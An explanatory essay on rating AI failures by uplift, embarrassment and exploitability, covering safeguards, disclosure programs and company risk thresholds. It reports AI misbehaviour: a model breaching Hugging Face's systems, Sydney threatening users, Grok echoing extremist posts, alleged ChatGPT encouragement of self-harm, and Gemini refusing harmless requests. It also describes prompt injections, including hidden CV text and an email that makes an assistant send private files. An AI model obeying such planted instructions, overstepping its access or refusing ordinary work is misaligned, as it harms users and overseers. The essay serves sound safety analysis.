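# Uplift, embarrassment and exploitability as measures of how bad an AI model failure is

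## What is being rated, and why the rating matters

A model failure is any output or action of an AI model that its developer meant to prevent. Examples include a chatbot that insults a customer, a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon, and an email program that sends its owner's files to a stranger. Developers hear about failures from their own testers, outside researchers and the press. They cannot treat every one as an emergency, so someone has to decide how bad each failure is and what to fix first.

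There are three main ways to rate how bad an AI model failure is. Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with a stated baseline, such as a search engine or a weaker model. Embarrassment is harm to the reputation of the company that built or deployed the model, whether or not anyone else suffers. Exploitability is how easily an attacker can use the flaw against a deployed system.

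Whether a model's behavior counts as a failure depends on what the developer intended, not on whether it causes harm. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company, which makes the Claude models, deliberately blocks some requests it believes are harmless to be surer of catching dangerous ones. A user who gets one of those harmless requests past the block has caused a model failure but probably hasn't hurt anyone. A count of failures includes cases like this one, so it gives a developer little information about how bad the failures are.

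### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The user takes a request the model would refuse if asked directly and surrounds it with other text that gets the model to answer.

Jailbreaks differ in how much they unlock. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works across many different requests, perhaps in unrelated fields. A non-universal jailbreak works for only one prompt or a few. An early universal jailbreak of ChatGPT worked on almost anything the model would otherwise refuse, from computer attacks to sexual content.

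"Many" is vague, so anyone running a test has to choose a number. When Anthropic invited outsiders to break a prototype filter, it gave them ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. A technique that worked on nine would have failed that test but would still have been useful to an attacker. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only requests that the company blocks as a precaution, and narrow if it unlocks some specific harmful behaviour. It typically rates narrow jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity, because their narrowness limits what an attacker can do.

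A prompt injection is a set of hostile instructions, hidden in material that a model reads, that make the model act against its user's interests. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate can influence the result without accessing the recruiter's system by adding hidden text to his CV that instructs the model to approve him for interview.

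The weakness arises because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is to work on as one run of text, and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of it. Nothing inside the model marks one part as an instruction and another as data. Databases once had a similar problem with hostile input, which programmers solved by submitting queries in a way that keeps data from running as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks language models may never have an equivalent fix. He advises designers to assume that an injection will sometimes succeed and to limit what the model can then do. If the model can call other software, an injection can do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to that software.

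Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term in 2022, defines it a little more widely in *Prompt injection*, a collection of his posts. He includes any attack that relies on an application joining untrusted text, even text the user types, to its developer's instructions. He insists on distinguishing it from "jailbreak" because the stakes differ. A jailbreaker wants something from the model, and any victim is a third party or the company. In the prompt injections that worry Willison most, the attacker is a stranger and the victim is the user, who has done nothing unusual. The two overlap because many chat products state some of their rules in text that the application places before the user's message, so injected text can sometimes override those rules and jailbreak the product.

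### What safeguards do

A safeguard is a measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm. Developers use several at once, and most failures worth rating have gotten past at least one.

The developer starts with refusal training, in which human raters score the model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer, including refusals of dangerous requests. The developer then constructs attacks on the model and trains it to withstand those too. The drawback, according to Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is that the developer needs specific examples of a failure to train against it, so attackers keep finding new ones and developers keep catching up. They cite a crowd-sourced effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

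Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that monitor the conversation and block requests or answers they flag as dangerous. Anthropic found that jailbreak attempts succeeded 86% of the time against a model without its first classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. Classifiers also block some harmless requests, which are called false positives. A developer can set a classifier to let through only what looks clearly safe, but this blocks more honest users as well as more attacks.

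Developers monitor mostly after the fact, by looking through past use for patterns of abuse, and can close the accounts behind them. Some misuse is hard to spot this way, particularly when a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. Strict enforcement can also shut out people doing legitimate safety research.

Developers layer these measures, hoping that one will catch what another misses. The layers have helped, and the success rate of attacks has been falling, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though it remains fairly high. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely jailbreak-proof. Developers should therefore expect a steady supply of failures, most of them small, and will need a way to sort them.

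### What a rating decides

A developer uses the rating to decide how to respond to a failure, and the possible responses take very different amounts of effort. The easiest is to do nothing. For example, people can get Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Anthropic does not try to prevent this, and it publishes those prompts itself.

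Patching immediately is more disruptive because it pulls engineers off other work. Anthropic has promised to begin emergency measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and it is setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels day and night. Widening a filter puts part of the burden on users. In June 2026, the company trained a new classifier against one reported technique, and the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Users may think this is fair if the technique was dangerous, but they get very little in return if it unlocked only what a weaker model would have supplied anyway.

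The most drastic response is to withdraw the model. That same month, a dispute over the severity of one jailbreak report led to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model, being offline for every user for more than two weeks. CNAS lists gentler steps that a government could ask for first, such as limiting access to people who have verified their identity. It also notes that if a jailbreak gives more people the means to attack computer systems, the government can help the likely targets strengthen their defences without changing the model.

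Ratings also determine which findings earn researchers a bounty and which are reported to governments. Some developers pay outside researchers for the flaws they report. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced a scheme focused on universal jailbreaks, which gives researchers with narrower findings some reason to argue that they are broader than they look. In June 2026, Anthropic promised to notify the relevant US officials of "significant" jailbreaks, but the industry had no agreed standard at the time for judging which ones were significant.

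### Severity and risk

Severity is how bad a flaw is if someone uses it. Risk also counts how likely that is, so a more severe flaw can carry less risk. Suppose one flaw would do 1,000 units of harm if used and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used in a given year, while a second would do 10 units of harm and has a 1 in 10 chance. The first is a hundred times as severe. But if risk is harm multiplied by probability, which is the simplest way to combine them, the first carries a risk of 0.1 units a year and the second a risk of 1 unit a year.

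People in software security have long had to defend this distinction. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* page, CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 score for software flaws, "is not a measure of risk". FIRST, the non-profit that owns the score, gives the same warning in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide*. It made the warning more prominent after hearing that people were using the score as though it measured risk. A proper risk assessment would typically add exposure (whether an attacker can reach the flawed system) and threat (whether anyone is trying to).

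For AI models, the probability of a harm is usually harder to estimate than its severity. Bengio and colleagues note that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-related harms remain limited for most risks. A rating presented as a measure of risk may therefore combine a fairly careful estimate of severity with a guess about likelihood.

### Harm to the public and harm to the company

A rating also depends on whose losses it counts. In a March 2024 post, Willison wrote that the most common danger from jailbreaks was the "screenshot attack", in which someone tricks a model into saying something embarrassing and publishes a screenshot, bringing the company bad publicity. The worst case he could imagine was a model helping a user commit a crime they could not have committed alone, though he knew of no real example at the time. A screenshot hurts the company, whereas such a crime would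 mainly hurt people who may never have used the model.

A failure that harms the public often harms the company responsible too. If a company's product leaks customers' files, it hurts those customers, and the company will suffer if they find out. But developers currently bear only some of the potential losses from the risks their models create, so a company that rated failures purely by its own expected losses would ignore some of the public's losses. The developer of a model and the business that deploys it are also often different firms, and an incident that humiliates one may barely affect the other.

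### Four invented test cases

The four failures below are invented. They are simple on purpose, so that the effect of each criterion is easy to see.

**Case A.** An airline runs a customer-service chatbot on a model licensed from a developer. A customer jailbreaks the chatbot, but only gets it to swear and mock the airline.

**Case B.** A general-purpose chatbot gives information about a dangerous substance that is in any library book. The developer had meant it to refuse, so this counts as a model failure. If the developer decided that textbook knowledge was acceptable, the same answer would no longer count as a failure, even though the model hadn't changed. Anthropic has made a similar choice in computer security, where it does not aim to block widely known practices of the kind that schools teach.

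**Case C.** In a prompt injection attack, an email assistant reads a message containing an attacker's instructions and follows them, sending the attacker private files. The attacker needs the victim's email address and a well-chosen paragraph, and the victim only has to ask for a summary of the day's mail.

**Case D.** One technique, known to only one research team, unlocks expert help with virology across many questions. It is a universal jailbreak within a single field. CNAS proposes a scale for how far a jailbreak has spread, from a single sophisticated team to a prompt that anyone can find online, and this jailbreak is at the bottom.

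The table ranks the four by each criterion, with 1 as the worst.

| Invented case | Uplift | Embarrassment | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Rude airline chatbot | 3= | 1 | 2 |
| B. Library-book chemistry | 3= | 2 | 3 |
| C. Email assistant leaks files | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| D. Virology technique, one team | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The uplift column is the easiest to defend. Expert help in virology could let some users do far more than they could alone. Whoever wrote the hostile email gains files he could not otherwise get, but they belong to only one person. Cases A and B give nobody any meaningful new ability.

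On exploitability, case C ranks first because any stranger can send an email, and case D ranks last because nobody outside the team has the technique. Anyone can try case A or case B. Case A ranks higher only because it uses a business's own system against that business, while case B just produces some text. Ranking the two equally would not be far wrong.

The embarrassment column is the least certain. Case A ranks first because a screenshot of it needs no explanation. Case B ranks second because a headline about a chatbot and a dangerous substance is unlikely to mention the library. Case C could easily rank first if the leak became public, but the victim may never notice that the files have gone.

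Several of these ranks depend on facts that could change quickly. If the virology technique appeared on a public forum, case D would rise sharply in the embarrassment and exploitability columns, but the uplift to any one user would not change. Case C would drop in every column if the assistant were no longer allowed to send mail without the user's approval.

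## The case for rating by uplift

People who rate failures by uplift think a failure matters only as far as it changes what happens in the world. Suppose a chatbot answers a question it should have refused, but the same answer is on the first page of a web search. The chatbot has barely helped anyone who wants to use the answer for harm. The developer has failed at something it tried to do, but fixing the failure would protect almost nobody. If the chatbot gives someone who wants to do harm something they could not have found or worked out alone, fixing the failure might save lives.

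Rating by uplift puts failures from different fields on one scale, expected harm, so a developer can compare a jailbreak in biology with one in computer security. The developer can also estimate how much harm a fix would prevent and weigh that against the extra false positives it would cause.

### Writing it as a formula

The view fits on one line:

added harm = number of attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance of success without it) × harm per success

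The number of attempts is how many people seriously try to do the harmful thing in a given period, such as a year. This is usually far smaller than the number who ask a model about it, since most of those are curious or are testing the model. The part in brackets is the uplift, which is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the model minus the chance that the same person would succeed without it. Uplift can be negative if the model confidently gives bad advice. Harm per success is the average damage from a successful attempt, measured in deaths, money or another unit the rater chooses.

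Suppose 200 people a year try a certain fraud, a model raises their chance of success from 5% to 8%, and each success costs a victim $50,000. The model adds six successful frauds a year, or $300,000 of harm.

This assumes that the same 200 people would have tried anyway, but a model that makes the fraud look easy may attract more. If the number of attempts rises to 300, there are 24 successes with the model and 10 without it, so the added harm is $700,000. More than half of that comes from the extra attempts. When the number of attempts changes, the rater should subtract the total expected harm without the model from the total with it. The same method applies when harm per success changes, which a model could raise by helping an attacker find a bigger target.

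A ratio or a difference can mislead if it appears alone, as these two invented attacks show.

| | Chance without the model | Chance with it | Ratio | Difference | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare attack | 0.1% | 0.4% | 4 | 0.3 points | 3 |
| Common attack | 50% | 60% | 1.2 | 10 points | 100 |

The rare attack looks much worse by the ratio, because the model has quadrupled the chance of success, but negligible by the difference. If both attacks are attempted equally often and each success does equal harm, the model adds about 33 times as much harm through the common attack. But the rare attack might be a biological weapon and the common one a stolen password. If each success in the rare attack did 100 times as much harm, the model would add three times as much harm through the rare attack as through the common one, and a biological weapon would do far more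 than 100 times the harm of a stolen password.

Small differences are also very hard to measure. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need more than 4,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.4%, compared with about 400 in each group for a rise from 50% to 60%.

### The marginal-risk framework of 2024

The idea has roots in a debate about open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Critics worried that a developer cannot monitor an open model or take it back. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that the debate should be about marginal risk, meaning how much risk open models add beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), they were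 following a recommendation from a policy brief that some of the same researchers had written. They adapted a method from computer security called threat modelling and set out six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would carry out the attack.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them, such as spam filters and laws.
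4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, perhaps with the help of AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

One of their examples of a model that merely duplicates an existing risk is one that provides biological information already on Wikipedia. Two researchers could agree that a model gives accurate facts about dangerous pathogens but disagree about whether it is a risk, because only one has checked whether those facts are already online. Existing defences matter too. A model may write a more convincing scam email, but if a spam filter catches it anyway, the scammer's chance of success hardly changes.

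Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that those six could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, not that the studies were wrong. They also applied all the steps to two threats. The marginal risk was low, they judged, for automated searches for software flaws, partly because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models let people without editing skills make such images on an ordinary laptop and good defences were hard to find.

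A rating by uplift needs a date because models' abilities change. The verdict on software flaws was about the models of early 2024 and is now out of date. *Path to Astra* reports that by September 2026 OpenAI had a model, Astra, that could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The framework was meant for decisions about releasing whole models, but its reasoning also applies to single failures. Someone with a working jailbreak of a closed model is in much the same position as someone who has removed an open model's refusals, at least until the developer notices. The framework's limits apply too. Kapoor and colleagues warn that it covers only known kinds of threat and gives no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of release.

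### Uplift thresholds in company frameworks

AI companies now use the same kind of comparison to decide how strongly to protect a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria that a danger must meet before the company tracks it most closely. One is severity, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Another is that the danger must be "net new", meaning that the same outcome could not be achieved at that scale, by that kind of attacker or for that cost with existing tools (from around 2021, for example) and no frontier AI. An attack that only a state laboratory could manage before would therefore be net new if a small group could now carry it out.

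OpenAI has two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention once connected to the right equipment. OpenAI requires robust safeguards before it releases a High model. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI has promised to halt development until it has specified sufficient safeguards.

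OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for meeting legal requirements in California and the European Union, has the same two thresholds and a tier below them. That tier is for models that offer minimal advantage over a search engine or only minor help to experts.

The High and Critical thresholds date from April 2025 and may not last much longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, said the company would change the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI still used the existing framework when it rated Astra Critical for computer security on September 1.

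Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, also has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, called non-novel weapons production (CB-1) and novel weapons production (CB-2). A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain catastrophic weapons and use them.

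CB-2 covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist and take such a weapon from design to use. Anthropic says the team might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, and that there are perhaps hundreds of such specialists. The baseline for comparison is a world with no AI better than the best of 2023.

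Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2 in May 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the older version covered assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and that the company regards the change as a clarification. Anthropic (2026) said the change was meant to track the threat more closely. The new wording is probably easier to apply, because replacing a specialist is a fairly definite standard, while assistance comes in degrees and a rater has to decide how much is enough. Raters applying CB-1 still have to decide what "significantly" means.

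Every developer could abuse the idea of marginal risk by claiming that its own model adds little risk because rival models are just as dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic both limit the use of this argument. OpenAI says it may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the risk report when this argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

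These thresholds apply to models, so they cannot rate a particular failure, but they help set an upper limit on how bad it can be, because a jailbreak can unlock only what the model is able to do. A biology jailbreak that gives a novice little help on a model far below CB-1 could be very serious on a model above it. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's thresholds, lists Claude Mythos Preview as having probably crossed CB-1. Anthropic's draft severity scale, CJS, applies the idea to individual jailbreaks by scoring how much capability each one adds.

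### Novices and experts

Both companies set the lower threshold at help to novices, meaning people with some technical training, and the higher one at help to experts or well-resourced teams. OpenAI describes the danger at High as more frequent attacks of known kinds, and the danger at Critical as a new threat that could kill millions. In the formula, novice uplift mostly raises the number of attempts and the chance of success, while expert uplift can also raise the harm per success.

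The argument for worrying about novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose one adult in a million would attempt mass murder with a biological weapon, and a country has 100 million adults, of whom 100,000 are trained biologists. That gives about 100 willing novices and 0.1 willing experts. If a model raises the novices' chance of success from 0.1% to 0.4%, it adds 0.3 expected attacks. If it raises the experts' chance from 50% to 60%, it adds 0.01. An expert's attack would have to be 30 times as deadly as a novice's for both increases to add the same number of expected deaths.

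It could easily be deadlier than that. A new pathogen that spread like COVID-19 could kill millions, while a crude attack by a novice might kill a few dozen. Experts may also be more willing to attack than the example assumes. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate training in science, and the FBI concluded that a US government biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

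Another reason to watch experts is that they can get useful help from a model earlier than novices can, because they know what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong. By the time a model can take a novice through a whole project, it has probably been helping trained people past particular obstacles for a while, so a developer who waits for proof of novice uplift may react late.

The world's leading specialists have less to gain from a model's help because they can already do most of the work. A competent biologist working outside their own field has more to gain, since they may lack only one or two skills, and there are far more people in this position. Expert uplift therefore probably deserves more weight for the worst outcomes. The number of novices may matter more for smaller attacks that use known methods.

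### Rating the four test cases

The table rates the four invented cases by what the failure does for each person who uses it.

| Invented case | Change in chance of success | Harm per success | Rating by uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Rude airline chatbot | None | Very small | Negligible |
| B. Library-book chemistry | Almost none | Possibly large | Negligible |
| C. Email assistant leaks files | Large | One person's private files | Moderate |
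| D. Virology technique, one team | Possibly large | Possibly enormous | High |

In case A, the customer could have written the insults himself. The criterion is most useful in case B, where the subject sounds alarming and a success could do great harm, but the uplift is close to zero. The uplift stays that low only while the chatbot gives the user no more help than the library book does. Diagnosing his mistakes, for example, would give him more.

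In case C, the attacker's alternative is an ordinary scam email that asks the victim for the files. If the email works 1 time in 100 and the hidden instructions work 50 times in 100, the uplift is 49 percentage points. Case D may well have a smaller uplift and still rank higher, because the harm per success is much greater.

Case D ranks first only if the rater assumes that attackers have the technique. Only one research team knows it now, so the number of hostile attempts using it is presumably zero, and the full formula gives an added harm of zero. To rate by uplift, people have to ignore the number of attempts or assume it is the same for every failure. The result measures severity rather than risk, and doesn't indicate how soon someone hostile will find the technique.

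### Failures with no attacker

Uplift gives no weight to some failures that hurt the user directly. Suppose a chatbot encourages a suicidal user, or tells a patient to stop taking a medicine she needs. Nobody has gained a new ability, so the uplift is zero. A developer who rated failures only by uplift would rate these as less serious than a jailbreak that saved a fraudster ten minutes. Uplift does count Case C, where the user is also the victim, because an attacker gains from it.

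A defender of the criterion can reply that it is only for rating misuse and developers have other rules for harm to users. Anthropic limits its scaling policy to catastrophic risks and deals with other concerns through its usage policy and research on societal impacts. OpenAI similarly handles persuasion outside its framework and says it studies how models affect people's emotional well-being. This is a fair account of how the companies divide the work, but it is less helpful to a manager with one team of engineers who must choose between fixing a weapons jailbreak and fixing a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

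A better reply is that the rater can still compare the harm with and without the failure when there is no attacker. Suppose a million vulnerable people use a chatbot in a year, and the failure raises the share who come to serious harm from 0.02% to 0.03%. The failure has then harmed 100 people who would otherwise have been all right. The arithmetic is the same as for an attack, with users in place of attempts. This measure still counts only changes in the world, but it is no longer uplift in the strict sense, because nobody has become more capable of anything.

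The broader version also covers damage that a model does by itself. Axios reported that in 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The model was itself the attacker, so it makes little sense to ask how much it helped one, but a rater can still compare what happened to Hugging Face with what would have happened without the model.

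## The case for counting embarrassment

Embarrassment is the easiest of the three criteria to dismiss, because a "screenshot attack", in which someone shares a screenshot of a model's embarrassing output, brings a company bad press and little else. In March 2024, Willison doubted that jailbreaks often did anything worse, because determined criminals already had plenty of other sources of information. He thought prompt injections were far more serious.

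On this view, a company may fix an embarrassing failure to protect its business, but nobody else has much reason to care. Willison's doubt about criminals is out of date. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attack planning. If anything, this makes embarrassment look less important, because an engineer who spends a week fixing a rude chatbot can't spend it fixing a jailbreak that terrorists could use.

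Embarrassment still deserves some weight, because a humiliating failure may be a sign of a worse one, or may already have hurt someone.

### What a screenshot reveals about control

People outside a company can't see most of its internal tests, so they judge its control over a model largely by how the model behaves in public. Even a harmless failure can be useful evidence. Willison likes to introduce prompt injection with a translation app. A user types a request to talk like an eighteenth-century pirate, and the app does so instead of translating. The result is harmless, but the app has followed the user's instructions over its developer's. The same weakness in an email assistant would let a stranger steal the owner's mail. A developer who rated the app's failure by uplift would give it zero and might overlook the weakness.

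The best-known case is Sydney, Microsoft's internal name for the chatbot it launched in its Bing search engine, to a limited group, on February 7, 2023. Within ten days, Sydney had threatened users, insisted to one that it was still 2022, and told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter, that it loved him. None of this gave anyone a new ability. On February 17, Microsoft limited users to five turns (a question and a reply) per chat and 50 per day. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long chats could confuse the model.

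The limit made Sydney harder to reach but did not remove the underlying weakness. In a talk on May 2, 2023, Willison described a website, released the day before, that contained hidden instructions. When Bing's browser sidebar read the page, those instructions made the chatbot take up its old Sydney persona. Someone could use the same technique, called prompt injection, to give Bing other instructions.

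A single screenshot of a chatbot misbehaving is weak evidence that it misbehaves often. Suppose one chatbot misbehaves in 1 of every 10,000 conversations and another in 1 of every 10 million, and each has 100 million conversations a day. The first produces 10,000 failures a day and the second produces 10. Someone will probably post a screenshot from each, so a screenshot hardly helps to tell them apart.

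A likelihood ratio compares the chance of seeing a piece of evidence under two explanations. For one screenshot from all those conversations, the ratio is close to 1. But if a tester picks 1,000 ordinary conversations at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is about 10% for the worse chatbot and 0.01% for the better one, a ratio of nearly 1,000. An embarrassing failure is therefore strongest as evidence about control when ordinary users run into it, or when most people who repeat the question get the same result.

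The antisemitic posts by Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, were fairly strong evidence by this standard. On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public replies. Some users had goaded it, but xAI traced the behaviour to a change the company had made, which was live for about 16 hours and led Grok to echo extremist posts. The company deleted posts, removed the faulty instructions and apologised four days later. It had changed a widely used model without first catching the effects, and it could have missed a mistake in its safeguards against weapons requests in the same way.

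### Harm that uplift misses

Some failures that embarrass a company also harm its customers. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned Jake Moffatt, a passenger whose grandmother had died in November 2022. Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. The policy on another page of the airline's website did not allow applications after travel.

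Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for flights that would have cost $979.48 at the reduced fare. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt, and the tribunal called this argument "a remarkable submission". In February 2024, the tribunal ordered the airline to pay the $650.88 difference, plus interest and fees, but did not order any change to the chatbot.

The ruling made Air Canada look foolish, but Moffatt had lost money, and any other customers who got the same answer may have lost money without complaining. No attacker was involved, so the uplift was zero. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, and Air Canada did not explain to the tribunal how its system worked, so the chatbot may have been simpler than a modern language model. But a language model that gave the same wrong answer would have cost Moffatt just as much.

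The victims can also be people who never used the product. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of X asked Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images, and Grok posted the results publicly. On January 9, X restricted image generation on the platform to paying subscribers. Five days later, it announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The scandal embarrassed xAI, but the people in the photographs suffered far more. Uplift captures much of this harm, because Grok, like the open models that Kapoor and colleagues examined, made such images easier for abusers to create.

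Uplift is a much worse measure of some of the failures alleged in lawsuits against OpenAI. On October 14, 2026, eight US states sued the company under their consumer protection laws. According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. The states still have to prove these allegations. OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average could still include a few teenagers who use it for many hours a day, and they may be the ones most at risk.

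The states also allege that ChatGPT has helped users plan mass shootings, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Uplift covers that allegation because it involves an attacker, but it doesn't cover the ones about medical advice and suicide.

The broader with-and-without comparison counts these harms without considering reputation. But if a company rates failures only by uplift in the strict sense, these harms may affect its priorities only through bad publicity.

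### What lost trust costs

Bad publicity can also lead a company to withdraw a useful feature. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced historically absurd pictures, including Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms of the Second World War. Google paused Gemini's images of people on February 22 and began to restore them only in late August, at first for some paying users. Google explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. The pictures caused offence but little other damage, whereas the pause meant that for six months a teacher who wanted an ordinary picture of a class had to use another tool.

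The harm from lost trust, like uplift, has to be measured against a baseline, which here is the help users get after they leave. Suppose a chatbot gives each of two million people $5 worth of help a month, and a scandal drives away 5% of them for a year. Those 100,000 people lose $6 million worth of help. If they switch to a rival that gives them $4 worth a month, they lose only $1.2 million. If the original chatbot was giving dangerous medical advice, some of them may be better off for leaving, since losing trust in a model harms users only when the model deserved that trust.

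Scandals don't always drive customers away. Six days after Grok's antisemitic posts, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, though it had presumably chosen xAI before the posts appeared. ChatGPT has nearly half of the American market, according to the states suing OpenAI, although the company also faces dozens of private lawsuits. It might have had even more users without the lawsuits. Even so, these examples are a reason to doubt a company's claim that one embarrassing answer will destroy public trust. In the Gemini case, the clearest harm to users came from Google pausing the feature.

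### Does publicity speed up fixes?

Microsoft had some warning about Sydney before the launch. On November 23, 2022, a user in India posted on the company's support forum that the chatbot had written "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but found that they resembled those users got in February. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, recognised the same arguing and gaslighting in the forum thread. Microsoft confirmed that it had begun testing a chat feature called Sydney, based on earlier models, in India in late 2020.

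The new Bing came out 76 days after that complaint and behaved in much the same way. Ten days later, after heavy press coverage, Microsoft limited the length of chats. The following week, it wrote that its internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate sessions. That may be true, but Matsakis (2023) reported in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* that the belligerent replies had already appeared during the company's own tests in India.

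xAI's record has a sharper contrast. In October 2025, three months after Grok's antisemitic posts, Barton-Cooper emailed the company a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots of several very harmful answers, among them redacted evidence of detailed guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

| Failure | How the company heard | First known response |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney's hostile replies | Support forum, November 2022 | Similar behaviour at launch, 76 days later |
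| Sydney's hostile replies | Press coverage, February 2023 | Limit on chats within days |
| Air Canada's wrong advice | Customer's email, February 2023 | Note to update the chatbot, after three days |
| Gemini's historical images | Social media and press, February 2024 | Pause within days |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Public posts, July 2025 | Deletion the same day |
| Universal jailbreak of Grok | Private email, October 2025 | Automated reply only |
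| Grok's sexualised images | Public posts, around New Year 2026 | First restrictions by January 9 |

Companies reacted to all four public scandals within about two weeks, sometimes within days, while their responses to quieter reports were weaker. But the sample is small, and it is biased because the public usually never hears about privately reported failures that a company fixes quickly. A company's first response also doesn't show whether it fixed the problem. Air Canada promptly noted that its chatbot needed an update but still fought Moffatt's claim, and xAI may have acted on Barton-Cooper's email without telling him.

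A fair comparison would need a large number of reports, both public and private, with the dates on which developers received each one and fixed the failure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that how quickly companies respond remains opaque to policymakers and the public. They want an independent organisation to collect reports and publish how long failures in each model take to fix, which would help settle the question.

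Barton-Cooper and Gleave also see the effect of outside pressure in Anthropic's reporting channels. Researchers who report biological or chemical jailbreaks through its bounty program must sign a non-disclosure agreement. After the US government's intervention over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic opened a channel for computer-security jailbreaks that requires no such agreement and lets researchers publish once they have agreed on the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference reflects outside pressure more than the severity of the risk. Their inference is plausible, since a biological weapon could do at least as much harm as a cyberattack.

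Lawsuits can have a similar effect, though they work through money and court orders as well as embarrassment. In August 2026, Meta agreed to strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement that covered claims by nearly every US state. The same month, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with tighter safeguards and parental controls. Florida had sued the company two months earlier, and the eight states sued two months later. Florida's lawsuit may have sped up the release, or OpenAI may have planned it well before the suit.

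### The case against rating by reputation

A reputation depends on what people notice, and they notice what is vivid and easy to understand. Anyone could see what was wrong with Grok's antisemitic posts. The jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported was probably much more dangerous, if the chemical-weapon guidance was accurate and hard to find elsewhere, but the public could not see it. If xAI had ranked the two failures by embarrassment, it would probably have put the less dangerous one first.

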